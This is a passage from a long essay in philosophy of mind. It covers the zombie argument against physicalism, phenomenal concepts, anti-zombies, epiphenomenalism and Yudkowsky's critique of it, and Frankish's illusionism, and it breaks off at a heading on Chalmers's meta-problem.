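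### Identities that only observation reveals

More conservative physicalists say that toothache is identical to a brain state, so neither could exist without the other, though nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defend this view and deny that being able to conceive of something shows that it is possible. On their account, the woman really is in pain, and her pain is physical.

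Chalmers thinks the obvious model, water, does not help physicalists. People who conceive of water without H2O have a real possibility in mind, a planet with XYZ instead of H2O. Kripke similarly explained that someone who imagines heat without molecular motion is imagining that something else causes the sensation of heat. But a physicalist can't say that someone who imagines the brain state without pain is only imagining it without the feeling of pain, because the feeling is the pain.

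The physicalist therefore needs what Chalmers calls a *strong necessity*, a truth that holds in every possible world, whichever way we consider the world, but that even perfect reasoning could not establish. None of Kripke's examples is a truth of this kind. Chalmers examines many other candidates. Some theists believe that God exists in every possible world although no argument proves it, and some philosophers think that no possible world has laws of nature different from ours. Chalmers rejects both views. He finds the Continuum Hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, harder to dismiss, since there might be mathematical truths that no one could ever know. But he doubts that this claim is definitely true or false. He also points out that nobody can clearly imagine a mathematical truth failing, whereas he thinks people can clearly imagine a zombie.

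Some strong necessities would not help the physicalist even if they existed. If God existed in every possible world, P could not be true without God, but that would not make God physical. Similarly, if a law linking brain states to non-physical pains held in every world, zombies would be impossible but dualism would still be true. The physicalist's claim of identity rules this out, because if the pain is the brain state, there is no second thing for a law to link to it.

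Chalmers also argues that we have no use for a kind of possibility that is independent of what we can coherently conceive. A scientist who wonders whether the laws of nature differ from what she thinks has to consider a range of coherent situations, and so does a reader following a story about zombies. We need those situations to make sense of what people think and say, but Chalmers sees no need for a narrower set of "really possible" worlds as well. He also sees no reason why what we can conceive would be a guide to such a set, which might contain only one world, or 37.

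A physicalist who denied any link between conceivability and possibility would have trouble answering this. But she could treat conceivability as good evidence of possibility, which other evidence can outweigh. Balog mentions the argument for physicalism from causal closure as one source of such evidence. The physicalist still has to explain why we can't discover by reasoning that pain is identical to a brain state, when we can discover that water is identical to H2O.

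### Loar's account of phenomenal concepts

In the 1990s, the philosopher Brian Loar offered an explanation based on phenomenal concepts, the concepts people use to think about what their experiences are like. A hiker who keeps coming across the same kind of plant may learn to recognise it on sight and think of it as "that sort of cactus". A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same species. The hiker could understand both concepts perfectly without knowing that they pick out the same plant. Loar thought that someone with a toothache similarly recognises it as "that feeling again", while a neurologist thinks of it as a certain pattern of brain activity, and that both concepts pick out the same property.

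This would explain why zombies seem possible even if they aren't. According to *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, physicalists of this kind hold that our phenomenal concepts are isolated from all our others. However much physical information someone has, she can still think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is absent. We could think this even if physicalism were true, so being able to think it is not evidence that physicalism is false.

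Loar saw that pain differs from the cactus in one way. The hiker recognises the plant by its look, which a plastic replica could share, but the woman doesn't recognise her toothache by some further sign that could occur without it. Loar said her concept picks out the feeling directly. Frankish sketches how that might work in a purely physical creature. The concept might refer to a brain state because that state regularly causes her to use it, or because evolution selected the concept to indicate that state. It would then refer to something physical without presenting it as physical.

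Chalmers objects that in every ordinary case, two unconnected concepts refer to the same thing because at least one of them does so indirectly. The hiker's and the botanist's concepts refer to the same plant because the plant causes a certain look. If neither the woman's concept nor the neurologist's refers indirectly, he sees no reason to expect them to refer to the same thing, and he says Loar has assumed the necessary link he set out to explain. Frankish thinks the objection fails if what a concept refers to depends on what causes people to use it. People can't discover those causes by reasoning alone, so they can't discover by reasoning alone that two concepts refer to the same thing.

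Hill and McLaughlin argued instead that pain and brain states seem separable because we use different mental faculties to think about them. Chalmers answers that we also use different processes to think about colour and shape, and no one infers that red squares are impossible. He is right that the origin of an intuition doesn't show that it is false. But if there is independent evidence that pain is a brain state, Hill and McLaughlin need only explain why the identity would seem doubtful even if it were true.

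Polcyn's *The Conceivability Argument and the Intuition of Dualism* takes up a related suggestion by David Papineau, who thinks that everyone has a stubborn intuition that dualism is true. Polcyn argues that if people could have this intuition in a purely physical world, the intuition best explains why their judgements about separating mind from body go wrong.

### Chalmers's dilemma

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2006), Chalmers argued that no explanation of this kind could succeed. He used C to stand for whatever feature of our psychology the physicalist appeals to, such as having isolated concepts that pick out experiences directly, and asked whether "P and not C" is conceivable.

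1. If "P and not C" is conceivable, then the physical facts do not explain why we have C, and the physicalist has swapped one gap for another.
2. If "P and not C" is not conceivable, then any zombie we conceive of has C.
3. Zombies do not know about experience as we do, because they have no experience to know about.
4. So if zombies have C, C cannot explain how we know about experience.
5. So either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our situation.

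Chalmers says the feature must be powerful enough to explain our situation and "tame enough to be explained in physical terms". *Phenomenal Concepts Strategy and Chalmers' Argument* points out that the strategy needs both, because if physical facts did not explain C, an account of C might describe the gap well but would not counter it.

Whether step 4 is right depends on what C has to explain. A zombie philosopher also finds it hard to see how brain activity could hurt, or at least writes that it is hard. If C only has to explain why people say such things and find physicalism hard to believe, it could be a feature that zombies share. Chalmers also wants C to explain how the woman knows that her tooth hurts, which the zombie does not know.

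Murillo-Lara objects that this gets wrong why zombies cannot be in our situation. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so if being in our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, they cannot be used to test what explains it. A physicalist can also answer that in any real creature, the physical facts that give it C also give it pain. A creature with C but no pain is the original zombie, which she has already denied is possible. The dilemma shows that phenomenal concepts do not make it obvious how a brain state could be a pain, but it gives someone who already accepted that pain is a brain state much less reason to change her mind.

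### Anti-zombies

Frankish tried to neutralise the zombie argument with a parallel argument for physicalism. A *bare physical duplicate* of the woman has all her physical properties and no non-physical ones. An *anti-zombie* is a bare physical duplicate of her that has exactly her experiences and exists in a bare physical duplicate of our universe. Its toothache is something physical, not an extra thing that its brain produces.

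1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If they are possible, then their physical features are enough, by themselves, for their experiences.
4. The woman has the same physical features.
5. So her physical features are enough for her experiences, and physicalism is true.

The zombie argument and the anti-zombie argument can't both be sound. Both concern the same world, which has every physical feature of ours and nothing else. The woman's duplicate there is a zombie if it feels nothing and an anti-zombie if it has toothache. Someone who thinks that whatever is conceivable is possible must therefore show that one of the two descriptions is incoherent. Frankish concludes that defenders of zombies have a heavier burden than they realised, because they must show that the idea of an anti-zombie is contradictory as well as deny that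 the idea of a zombie is.

Their reason also can't rely on the conceivability of zombies, because that would be circular. And it can't be enough to refute physicalism by itself, because then they wouldn't need the zombie argument. Frankish suspects that no reason could meet both conditions.

Peter Marton (1998) and Scott Sturgeon (2000) had published similar arguments, which began from the claim that physicalism is conceivable. Chalmers replied that many people find it very hard to imagine that experience is a physical process. He added that if zombies are conceivable and conceivability entails possibility, a perfect reasoner could rule out physicalism. Frankish thinks this only sets one intuition against another, because a physicalist can start from anti-zombies and rule out zombies in the same way. He also denies that the difficulty of imagining physicalism matters. It is much harder to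 imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were one person than that they were two, but reasoning alone can't rule out either.

A dualist could add that someone who tries to imagine an anti-zombie may only picture neurons firing alongside a toothache, which is what dualists believe happens. She has to imagine that the firing *is* the toothache, and it is hard to tell whether she has succeeded. Sepetyi (2019), in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*, takes Chalmers's side and develops his reply. But it is just as hard to tell whether someone has imagined the neurons firing without the toothache or has only imagined the neurons and not thought about the toothache, so neither side can settle the matter by trying harder to imagine its case.

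Frankish later became an illusionist, but he did not dismiss experience in this paper. He defined the felt properties of experience only as whatever people refer to when they talk about what their experiences are like. He thought most physicalists should conclude that conceivability doesn't entail possibility, a conclusion that undermines both his own argument for physicalism and the argument for dualism.

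According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. Campbell, Copeland and Deng (2017) argued that every conceivability argument has a mirror argument, and that nobody can reject the mirror argument without undermining the original. They called all conceivability arguments "logically bankrupt". If they are right, the problem affects conceivability arguments on any subject, including Descartes's argument that his mind could exist without his body.

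### Balog's zombie philosophers

Balog imagined zombies making the argument against physicalism. Frank Jackson set out a version of that argument in lectures in Oxford. If zombies are possible, there is a world where his zombie twin gives the same lectures, word for word, in a zombie Oxford. Balog reconstructs Jackson's argument as having three premises.

1. If physicalism is true, a perfect reasoner could deduce every truth from the complete physical description of the world.
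2. People feel pain.
3. Nobody could deduce from the physical description that people feel pain.

It follows that physicalism is false. But when the zombie twin draws this conclusion, he is mistaken, because everything in his world is physical. So at least one of his premises must be false. Balog argues that if Jackson's premises are true, then so are the zombie's. The first premise, if true, is true in every world. In the second, the zombie's word "pain" doesn't mean what ours does, but she thinks it refers to some physical state of his, so his statement that people are in pain is true. The third holds for him if it holds for Jackson, because his concept is no more connected to the concepts of physics than Jackson's is. If she is right, Jackson's premises can't all be true, because the zombie would then have a valid argument with true premises and a false conclusion. Balog concludes that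 Jackson's first premise is false, and that a truth can be physical even if nobody could deduce it from physics.

Chalmers rejects her account of the second premise. He thinks that when a zombie says "someone is conscious", it says something false. He also thinks that if zombies debated whether experience exists, those who denied it would be right. In a passage from *The Conscious Mind* that McDermott quotes, Chalmers says of his zombie twin that in its universe "the materialists are right and he is wrong".

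Balog and Chalmers disagree about what a zombie's word "pain" refers to. If words refer to whatever regularly causes people to use them, Balog is right, because something in the zombie's brain makes him say "pain" whenever he has a bad tooth. Chalmers thinks that our concepts of experience get their content partly from the experiences themselves, so a zombie could not have those concepts. Awkwardly for this reply, a zombie Chalmers and a zombie Dennett would make the same arguments as the originals, but the zombie Dennett would be right. So whatever makes Chalmers right in our world can't affect what he writes.

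### Goff's disembodied subjects

The zombie argument did not rule out Russellian monism, because "mass" may refer to something whose nature we don't know. Philip Goff (2010) tried to close this loophole with what he called ghosts, which are subjects that have experiences but no physical nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that ghosts are conceivable and therefore possible, and that their possibility refutes physicalism, including the Russellian version.

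To conceive of a zombie, we have to conceive of the woman's physical properties, and we may be wrong about what those are. A ghost with toothache closes this loophole because we conceive of the toothache and nothing physical, so it doesn't matter what mass turns out to be. If the ache could exist entirely alone, it can't be a brain state or whatever lies beneath one.

Descartes had argued similarly from the thought that he might exist without a body. In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter argues that anyone who accepts the zombie argument's link between conceivability and possibility must also accept it for ghosts, and that the method therefore threatens Russellian monism at least as much as ordinary physicalism.

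Physicalists can answer Goff in the ways they answer Chalmers. According to the encyclopedia, they will probably apply their arguments against the conceivability of zombies to ghosts too. A functionalist, for instance, can say that a subject that has an ache and nothing else has no state with the causal role of a toothache. Balog finds a world that contains experiences and nothing else "barely intelligible". A physicalist who grants that ghosts are conceivable can still deny that they are possible, as she does with zombies. Many physicalists allow that other worlds may contain minds made of non-physical stuff organised as ours are, so her objection has to be that Goff's ghost has nothing that could be organised, not merely that something non-physical has an experience.

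### What a physicalist gains and pays by keeping experience

A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state can agree with the woman about almost everything. Her tooth hurts, she knows it, and the pain makes her ring the dentist, since brain states cause actions. Chalmers's dualism makes it hard to accept that the pain causes her to ring, and Balog lists other problems. A dualist needs many basic laws linking complicated brain states to apparently simple feelings, unlike any laws that scientists have found. He must also deny causal closure, accept epiphenomenalism or say that her hand's movement to her jaw has two sufficient causes.

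The physicalist must accept an identity that even someone who knew every physical fact could not discover by reasoning, unlike the identity of water with H2O. Phenomenal concepts may explain why this identity is hard to believe, but they don't explain why one brain state should hurt and another should feel like an itch, or like nothing. Joseph Levine does not claim that zombies are possible, but he sees no way to answer that question and thinks it would remain even if they were impossible.

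Dennett would say no such question remains once we have explained everything the brain state does. The physicalist who keeps experience can't say that, because she agrees with Chalmers that explaining what the state does leaves something about the pain unexplained. She disagrees with him only about whether it is non-physical.

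## Whether we could know about experience that has no effects, 1996–2016

If the woman's toothache is a brain state, it can easily be part of what makes her say that her tooth hurts. It is harder to explain how a non-physical toothache could be. If causal closure holds, physical causes are enough to produce her words, and she would have said the same thing without any pain. Critics of dualism ask how she could then know about the pain. This is the strongest argument for dismissing an extra, non-physical experience, and a dualist has stated it most clearly.

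Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, calls the problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement. A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience, such as "my tooth hurts" or "no physical theory could explain this feeling". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, quotes Chalmers's description of his own zombie twin. The twin spends absurd amounts of time at his computer writing about consciousness, says he especially loves deep greens and purples, and often argues with zombie materialists, but he has no experience at all.

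1. The twin's world obeys the laws of physics, so there is a physical explanation of everything he says and writes.
2. His world contains no experience, so that explanation does not depend on experience.
3. Every process in the twin's body also takes place in Chalmers's body, so the same explanation applies to what Chalmers says and writes.
4. So nobody needs to mention experience to explain why Chalmers says that he has it.

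Chalmers found this "at once delightful and disturbing", but he didn't think it obviously refuted him. He devoted a chapter to the problem, with sections on how we can know about our experiences, remember them and refer to them.

A physicalist does not face this problem. Someone who tracked every molecule in a kettle could explain why it boils without using the word "temperature", but their description would still include temperature. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that it makes no sense to imagine our world exactly as it is but without temperature. If pain is related to the brain as temperature is to the molecules, a complete physical explanation of the woman's words already includes her pain. The paradox arises only for someone who thinks the pain could be missing while all the physical causes remained.

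### What the twin means

Suppose the woman smells roasting coffee and says "I love that smell", and her zombie twin says it too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this case raises the question of whether the twin is mistaken, lying, somehow telling the truth or saying nothing meaningful. Thomas (1996), in *Zombie Killer*, argues that every answer causes trouble for people who believe that zombies are possible.

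If the twin is lying, it must know that it has no experience and hide the fact. Its brain would need something to hide it with that the woman's brain lacks, so the twin would not be a copy. It would also have to know when to lie. Thomas points out that a philosopher can tell the story of Mary and her black-and-white room using only ordinary words such as "see", "red" and "know". The twin has to use those words truthfully all day, so it could not tell from the story that it now needed to lie.

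Chalmers thinks his twin is sincere but wrong in claiming to have experience. Thomas objects that people normally make mistakes because of a flaw in their thinking, but the twin thinks exactly as well as the person it copies. He adds that if the twin can be wrong about this, we can't rule out that we are wrong too.

The first of these objections is weak. A collector who owns a Vermeer and one who owns a perfect forgery may reason equally well about what is on their walls, though only one of them is right. The second objection is much more serious, because it concerns how the woman can tell which collector she resembles.

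Perhaps the twin's words are true because they mean something slightly different. Balog suggested that when it says "pain", it might be talking about a state of its brain. Some zombies will also say that they have "qualia", just as some people do. Thomas doubts that the same explanation could work for that word, since philosophers use it for the very thing that has no counterpart in a zombie.

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defended Chalmers in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, thinks beliefs consist partly of experience, so a zombie has no beliefs and its words mean nothing. On his view, a zombie's book about consciousness would be no more mistaken than a bird's chirping. Chappell says that if monkeys at typewriters happened to produce Chalmers's book, a reader might find an argument in it, but the monkeys would not have given one.

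Thomas had already argued that if a zombie's talk about experience is meaningless, it is hard to confine the meaninglessness to that talk. We call "I have a jabberwock in my pocket" false, not meaningless, even though "jabberwock" refers to nothing. So the lack of anything to refer to would not make a zombie's talk about experience meaningless, and Chappell has to say that a zombie means nothing by "the sun will rise tomorrow" either. Thomas allows that someone could hold this consistently, and suggests that Searle might. But it is hard to believe that a zombie's remarks about trains and the weather mean nothing, when they would suit the occasion as well as anyone's and its directions to the station would get people there.

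Thomas concludes that zombies are impossible, which seems too strong. Someone who thinks zombies are possible can say without contradiction that the twin is sincerely mistaken. But she still needs to explain how we know that we are not making the same mistake.

### Attending to a pain that does nothing

Kirk, who by then no longer believed that zombies were possible, developed a different argument in the 2000s. In *Zapping the Zombies* he observes that Wittgenstein, Ryle and Dennett all argued against zombies, but that many philosophers think their arguments rely too much on behaviour and ignore what happens inside. Kirk's argument is about what happens inside, and starts from the fact that people do things with their experiences, such as attending to them, remembering them and comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "epistemic contact".

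1. If zombies are conceivable, so is a world in which people have the bodies of zombies and also have non-physical experiences that do nothing.
2. People in that world would be in epistemic contact with their experiences, because that is part of what it is to be conscious.
3. Attending, remembering and comparing are processes in which some changes cause others.
4. Experiences that do nothing can't take part in such a process, so the body must do all of it.
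5. The body is connected with the experiences only because it causes them and because they match its own processes in structure. Neither connection is enough for epistemic contact.
6. So people in that world both would and would not be in epistemic contact with their experiences, and zombies are not conceivable after all.

Suppose the woman thinks that her tooth hurts more today than it did yesterday. She can compare the two pains only if her brain kept some trace of yesterday. If pain has no effects, yesterday's brain state alone left that trace. She would therefore remember exactly what she remembers now even if yesterday's pain had been twice as bad, provided her brain state had been the same.

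Chalmers would reject step 5. He thinks that having an experience puts a person in touch with it, so no further process is necessary. That is plausible for a pain she is feeling now, but less so for yesterday's pain, which she no longer has. A dualist can say that her memory is nevertheless about that pain, since it comes from the brain state that accompanied it. Kirk would answer that this connects her memory with the brain state and not with the pain. Step 5 seems more convincing for memory than for present experience, but Kirk needs it to be beyond doubt to show a contradiction.

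### Yudkowsky's inner listener

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, tried to explain why the idea of zombies appeals to people who have never studied philosophy. He thinks they picture consciousness as someone inside them who hears their thoughts but does not speak them. When a man opens the refrigerator and finds no orange juice, the words "I'm out of orange juice" may run through his head. His auditory cortex probably represents the sounds of these words as if someone else had spoken them. It then seems easy to imagine the same words running through his brain with nobody there to hear them.

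But the man can also turn his attention to the listening, which Yudkowsky describes as catching the listener in the act. He may then think "I am aware of hearing my own thoughts" and say so out loud. His awareness seems to have led to a thought, and the thought seems to have moved his lips.

He compares the listener to a black box that aliens leave as a present. It doesn't boil water or turn lead into gold, and after many tests the owner decides that it has no effects. But he can see the box and feel its weight, and he has thanked the aliens for it. As a joke, the aliens have also left a second box in his living room that really has no effects, and he will never suspect that it is there.

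These examples weaken an intuition, but they don't show that anyone who believes in zombies contradicts herself. Chappell raised this objection, and Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Zombie Responses*. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. By definition, the zombie world contains every cause of what people visibly say, including the words "I am aware".
2. It seems very likely that my inner awareness is one of the causes of my saying those words.
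3. If the word "consciousness" refers to anything, it refers to that awareness or to whatever makes me say that I have it.
4. So the zombie world very likely contains consciousness.
5. By definition, it does not contain consciousness, so it is very likely impossible.

Yudkowsky says "likely" because he treats the second step as an empirical claim. He compares "consciousness" with "water", whose chemical nature people had to discover. This puts him closer to physicalists who accept that zombies are conceivable than to Dennett. If only observation can tell us what "consciousness" refers to, reasoning alone can't rule out a zombie. Chalmers would repeat his objection that the comparison with water fails, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

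In 2016 Yudkowsky published a shorter version of his 2008 post. In it he stated that nobody can know about a thing that has no effects, a general principle he had mostly left implicit in the original. Shoemaker had relied on much the same principle in 1975.

### How much a report is worth

Probabilities help show what goes wrong if experience has no effects. Let E be the hypothesis that the woman has experience, and R the fact that she thinks and says her tooth hurts. The likelihood ratio is the probability of R if E is true divided by the probability of R if E is false. When it is greater than 1, R is evidence for E.

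If experience has no effects, her brain will produce the same thoughts and words with or without it. Given the state of her brain, R is certain either way, so both probabilities are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1 as well. Suppose that before hearing from her we give E a probability of 0.5. After hearing from her, we should give it

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

A probability of 0.9 would likewise stay at 0.9. Repeating herself a thousand times or writing a book about her toothache would make no difference, because multiplying a probability by 1 leaves it the same.

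Now suppose that pain helps to cause such statements, and that without pain she would make this one only 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the probability of E rises from 0.5 to about 0.99.

A dualist may object that people can learn about things that have no effect on their evidence. A sailor can infer a storm from a falling barometer, although the storm hasn't caused the reading, because low pressure leads to both. Similarly, the woman's brain state may cause both her pain and her words, so anyone who already knows that this brain state produces pain can infer the pain from the words. But sailors know that a falling barometer indicates a storm because people have observed the weather that followed. If pain has no effects, every observation anyone has ever made would have been the same had the brain state produced no pain. We can still learn about the woman's brain from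 her words, but they can't support the law that is supposed to link her brain state to her pain.

The answer therefore depends on how probable E was to begin with. Yudkowsky thinks an epiphenomenalist should give her theory a very low initial probability because it makes three separate assumptions: that experience exists but has no effects, that an unrelated physical cause makes people talk about experience, and that a law makes what they say true. He called the third a miracle. Chappell replied that a law of nature isn't a miracle, since the constants of physics might also have been different, yet we don't think it lucky that they stay the same from one day to the next. Yudkowsky admitted in *Zombie Responses* that he had chosen the wrong word, but he still counted the law as an additional assumption that nothing else supports. That seems right, because even if the law made the match between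 pain and talk of pain dependable, it would still be a coincidence that people talk about the very thing the law produces.

The same reasoning applies to other people's pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if qualia have no physical effects, no one could know for certain that anyone else has them. Some philosophers think this is reason enough to reject the idea of zombies. Keith Campbell, who invented the imitation man, thought it counted in the idea's favour, because we really are ignorant of other minds.

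### Having the pain as evidence for it

Chalmers thinks the woman is acquainted with the pain of her toothache, which means that she is in direct contact with it and doesn't need to infer it from anything, including her own thoughts and words. In another passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers says "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that acquaintance also explains how her thoughts can be about the pain. Her zombie twin has no pain to be acquainted with, so nothing justifies what it says.

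On this view, the calculation used the wrong evidence. Her evidence is the pain itself, which has a probability of 1 if she is in pain and 0 if she has no experience. This evidence immediately raises the probability that she is in pain from 0.5 to 1. Chalmers is surely right that people do not learn that they have a toothache from hearing what they say about it.

Chalmers had also considered reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually gives true beliefs. The barometer reply relies on this kind of reliable connection. He argues that such a connection could never make anyone certain, because it might have failed without their knowing, whereas we are certain that we are conscious. The philosopher Tim Bayne replied that the same objection applies to acquaintance. This has some force, because the woman's twin is just as sure that it is acquainted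 with a pain. Chalmers can say that the woman has something her twin lacks, but her confidence doesn't depend on it.

Yudkowsky objects that even if Chalmers is acquainted with his experiences, the acquaintance did not cause any of his written defence of it. Chalmers's zombie twin typed the same defence for the same physical reasons. Yudkowsky distinguishes an inner Chalmers, who has the experiences, from an outer Chalmers, who writes the books. The outer Chalmers happens to be right in our world, but he does exactly the same things here as in the zombie world.

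Chalmers anticipated part of this. He thought the important question was whether he was justified, not whether his brain was, and that if dualism is true, he is more than his brain. But his brain still wrote the book. A jury might have conclusive evidence in a sealed envelope, never open it, and reach the correct verdict by tossing a coin. The evidence the jurors had would then have played no part in their verdict. Chalmers would say that the envelope is open, because he is aware of his pain. But if that awareness affects nothing he thinks or writes, it is hard to see what difference opening the envelope has made.

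Yudkowsky, who was interested in AI design, asked how a machine that could inspect and repair itself would judge the outer Chalmers. If it found a part of itself that recorded a belief whether or not the belief was true, it would treat the part as faulty. In *Zombie Responses* he added that the machine must judge each part by how reliably it works. Otherwise it might find a part that calculates 2 + 2 as 5, reflect that 2 + 2 does seem to equal 5, and leave the part alone. Yudkowsky thinks people who trust their own belief in an experience with no effects are making a similar mistake.

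None of this proves that acquaintance is impossible. Someone can insist that her pain justifies her belief without influencing it, but she has to accept that this justification played no part in causing the belief or anything she could say to defend it.

### Accepting zombies without accepting epiphenomenalism

In his post, Yudkowsky equates the belief that zombies are possible with the belief that experience has no effects. Other readers have also taken Chalmers to be an epiphenomenalist. Braddock, in *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, reads *The Conscious Mind* as arguing for the view. The book encourages this reading, since Chalmers says in its introduction that he has not disputed causal closure. But the zombie argument is about what could have been the case. Even if there could be a world where experience plays no part, it may still play a part in ours.

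Chalmers made this point himself in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He said he accepts the possibility of zombies but does not favour epiphenomenalism. He thinks the zombie argument leaves three options: epiphenomenalism, Russellian monism and interactionism, the view that non-physical experiences affect the brain. If Yudkowsky had a conclusive argument against epiphenomenalism, the other two options would remain.

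An interactionist can say that the woman's pain makes her ring the dentist, but must then deny causal closure, despite the evidence for it. On this view, at least one neuron in the woman's brain fires when physical causes alone would not have made it fire.

The interactionist's zombies are also stranger than the usual ones, because if pain makes a neuron fire in the woman, the same neuron has to fire in her zombie copy without the pain. Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers that such zombies would write papers about consciousness "for literally no reason", and that anyone who imagines them has left out part of the explanation. The interactionist could suppose that different physical laws make the neuron fire in the zombie's world, but a physicalist can object that the zombie is not an exact physical copy.

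Yudkowsky is right that zombies are impossible if the zombie world has to contain every cause of what we say and experience is one of those causes. But the argument against physicalism requires only that the zombie world contain everything physical. If experience causes some of our neurons to fire, the same neurons would fire without a cause in the zombie world, which is very odd but not a contradiction. So Chalmers is right that the possibility of zombies doesn't commit anyone to epiphenomenalism. The argument is less appealing for an interactionist, though, because people find zombies easy to imagine when they suppose that a zombie's brain works just as ours does.

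A Russellian monist doesn't have to deny causal closure. If experience, or something that makes up experience, underlies mass and charge, then it is involved whenever one particle acts on another. But this view relies on properties that nobody has observed and that the encyclopedia calls obscure. The monist also faces a version of the paradox. If a copy of the woman were made of Chalmers's schmass, it would still say that its tooth hurts, because the two have the same physical description. The monist can adapt Block's reply about the hydraulic computer and say that experience has this effect in us even if something else has it in the copy. But the woman would still have believed that she was in pain if her particles had been made of schmass.

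Kirk's argument survives this correction better than Yudkowsky's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who finds a zombie world conceivable should also find a zombie world with added inert qualia conceivable. If Kirk is right that the second world is contradictory, zombies are inconceivable too, whatever is true of experience in our world.

### Experience with effects, or no experience

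The following four claims can't all be true, unless the woman's beliefs have two sufficient causes at once.

1. The woman knows that she has experiences.
2. Nobody can know about a thing that makes no difference to what she believes.
3. Physical causes are enough to produce everything the woman believes and says.
4. Her experiences are not physical.

An epiphenomenalist gives up the second claim and relies on acquaintance. An interactionist says physical causes are not enough. Physicalists who accept that experience exists say it is physical, and Russellian monists say it underlies what physics describes. An illusionist says the woman has no experiences, at least as philosophers usually describe them, and so does not know that she has them.

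A critic who finds acquaintance unconvincing can conclude that experience must have effects, but needs another argument to conclude that experience doesn't exist. Yudkowsky drew only the first conclusion. He wrote in *Zombie Responses* that he was not being "eliminative about consciousness", and he expected scientists to find it among the physical causes of what people say about it. He also allowed that part of the answer might be realising that we had been asking the question in the wrong way.

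His test for explaining and explaining away, which depends on what causes a belief, can't settle the matter yet either. To apply it to toothache, we would have to know what makes the woman say her tooth hurts. Suppose neuroscientists trace her words back to a process that begins in the damaged tooth, takes over her attention and makes her want the pain to stop. A physicalist who keeps experience would say they had found her pain. An illusionist could accept every detail and say they had found what makes her believe in a private, indescribable quality that isn't there. Illusionists try to support their answer with a debunking argument, that if we can fully explain a belief without assuming it is true, the belief gives us no reason to think it is.

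## Illusionism and the explanation of why experience seems non-physical, 2016–2026

A debunking argument about experience needs a full explanation of why people believe in it. Frankish made this task central to the 2016 paper that proposed the name "illusionism". He rejected "eliminativism" because it makes the belief in felt qualities sound like a mere theoretical error, like the belief in demons, which people can give up. An illusion can go on affecting someone who knows that it is one. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed the paper with commentaries from supporters and opponents, and Frankish replied to them in *Not Disillusioned* (2016).

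### What illusionism denies and what it keeps

Frankish denies that experiences have phenomenal properties, by which he means felt qualities that determine what an experience is like. When the woman attends to her toothache, she seems to find such a quality, its painfulness. Frankish thinks nothing in her has this quality. But she does have a toothache in another sense. Her brain registers damage, places it in a particular tooth and records how bad it is. These states hold her attention and make her dread the dentist, and she is aware of them. Frankish is happy to call them conscious experiences, as long as nobody draws conclusions about their nature from the name.

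Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They think the painfulness of pain is real and physical, and that only some of its apparent features, such as being private or beyond description, are illusions. Strong illusionists think the painfulness itself is an illusion. Frankish defends the strong version and usually calls it just "illusionism".

Something in the woman's brain must still make her think that the ache has this quality. Frankish calls it a quasi-phenomenal property, meaning a physical property that introspection (a person's awareness of her own mental states) typically misrepresents as a felt quality. The property may be very complicated. In her case it might involve nerve signals from the jaw, the pull on her attention, her wish for the ache to stop and the memories it stirs up. She can't make out these details by introspection. She is aware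 of them together as one simple quality, and says that it just hurts.

Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that, from exactly the right angle, looks like a solid Penrose triangle, a figure that can't exist in three dimensions. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey thinks that some brain state similarly looks unremarkable to a scientist but seems magical to the person who has it. In his replies, Frankish adds that such a mistake can be useful. The best way to tell Gregory's object from similar ones is to check whether it looks like the impossible triangle. "Painful" may likewise pick out brain states that have nothing in common except the impression they give us.

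Frankish thinks people can keep talking about how things feel. After *King Lear*, a theatregoer may say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional king, since nobody on the stage was in anguish and the actor's gestures were not heart-breaking in themselves. Frankish thinks talk of painfulness is similar, except that most people don't realise it is fiction. If he is right, it is a further question whether pain matters as much as we think.

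Frankish also thinks that weak illusionism is unstable. Its defenders deny that there is anything private, intrinsic or indescribable about painfulness, and he asks what they have left. If they have only a state that makes people think they have a felt quality, they are strong illusionists too. In his commentary, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried to say what is left by listing uncontroversial examples of conscious and nonconscious states. He defined consciousness as the most obvious feature that only the conscious ones have. Frankish accepts the definition because it leaves open whether that feature is a felt quality or only something that makes people believe in one.

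His answer makes illusionism less shocking than it sounds. If the woman points to her jaw and says "I mean *this*", Frankish agrees that she means something real and disagrees with her only about its nature. But this makes it harder to distinguish his view from that of a physicalist who says pain is a brain state and people have some wrong ideas about it.

### Why introspection might be wrong

Opponents of physicalism usually begin with the strangeness of felt qualities, which physical descriptions never seem to explain and nobody can detect from outside. Frankish treats the same facts as evidence for illusionism. He argues that if a property resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

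Frankish also argues that we could be mistaken about the felt qualities of our experience. A felt quality can affect what someone thinks, says or remembers only if their mind represents it. Frankish imagines a "representational zombie", which has felt qualities but no representations of them. It couldn't report its pain, dread it or form any belief about it. So our own awareness of pain must also depend on representations, and we can't check by introspection whether they are accurate.

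This shows at most that a mistake is possible, and someone who believes in acquaintance will not grant even that. A physicalist who accepts that experience is real can reply that the woman's awareness of her toothache may just be incomplete. It may leave out the neurons, as people looking at a glass of water don't see the molecules but are not under an illusion. Frankish's view requires her to be wrong about the pain, not just ignorant of what it consists of.

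### Chalmers's meta-problem

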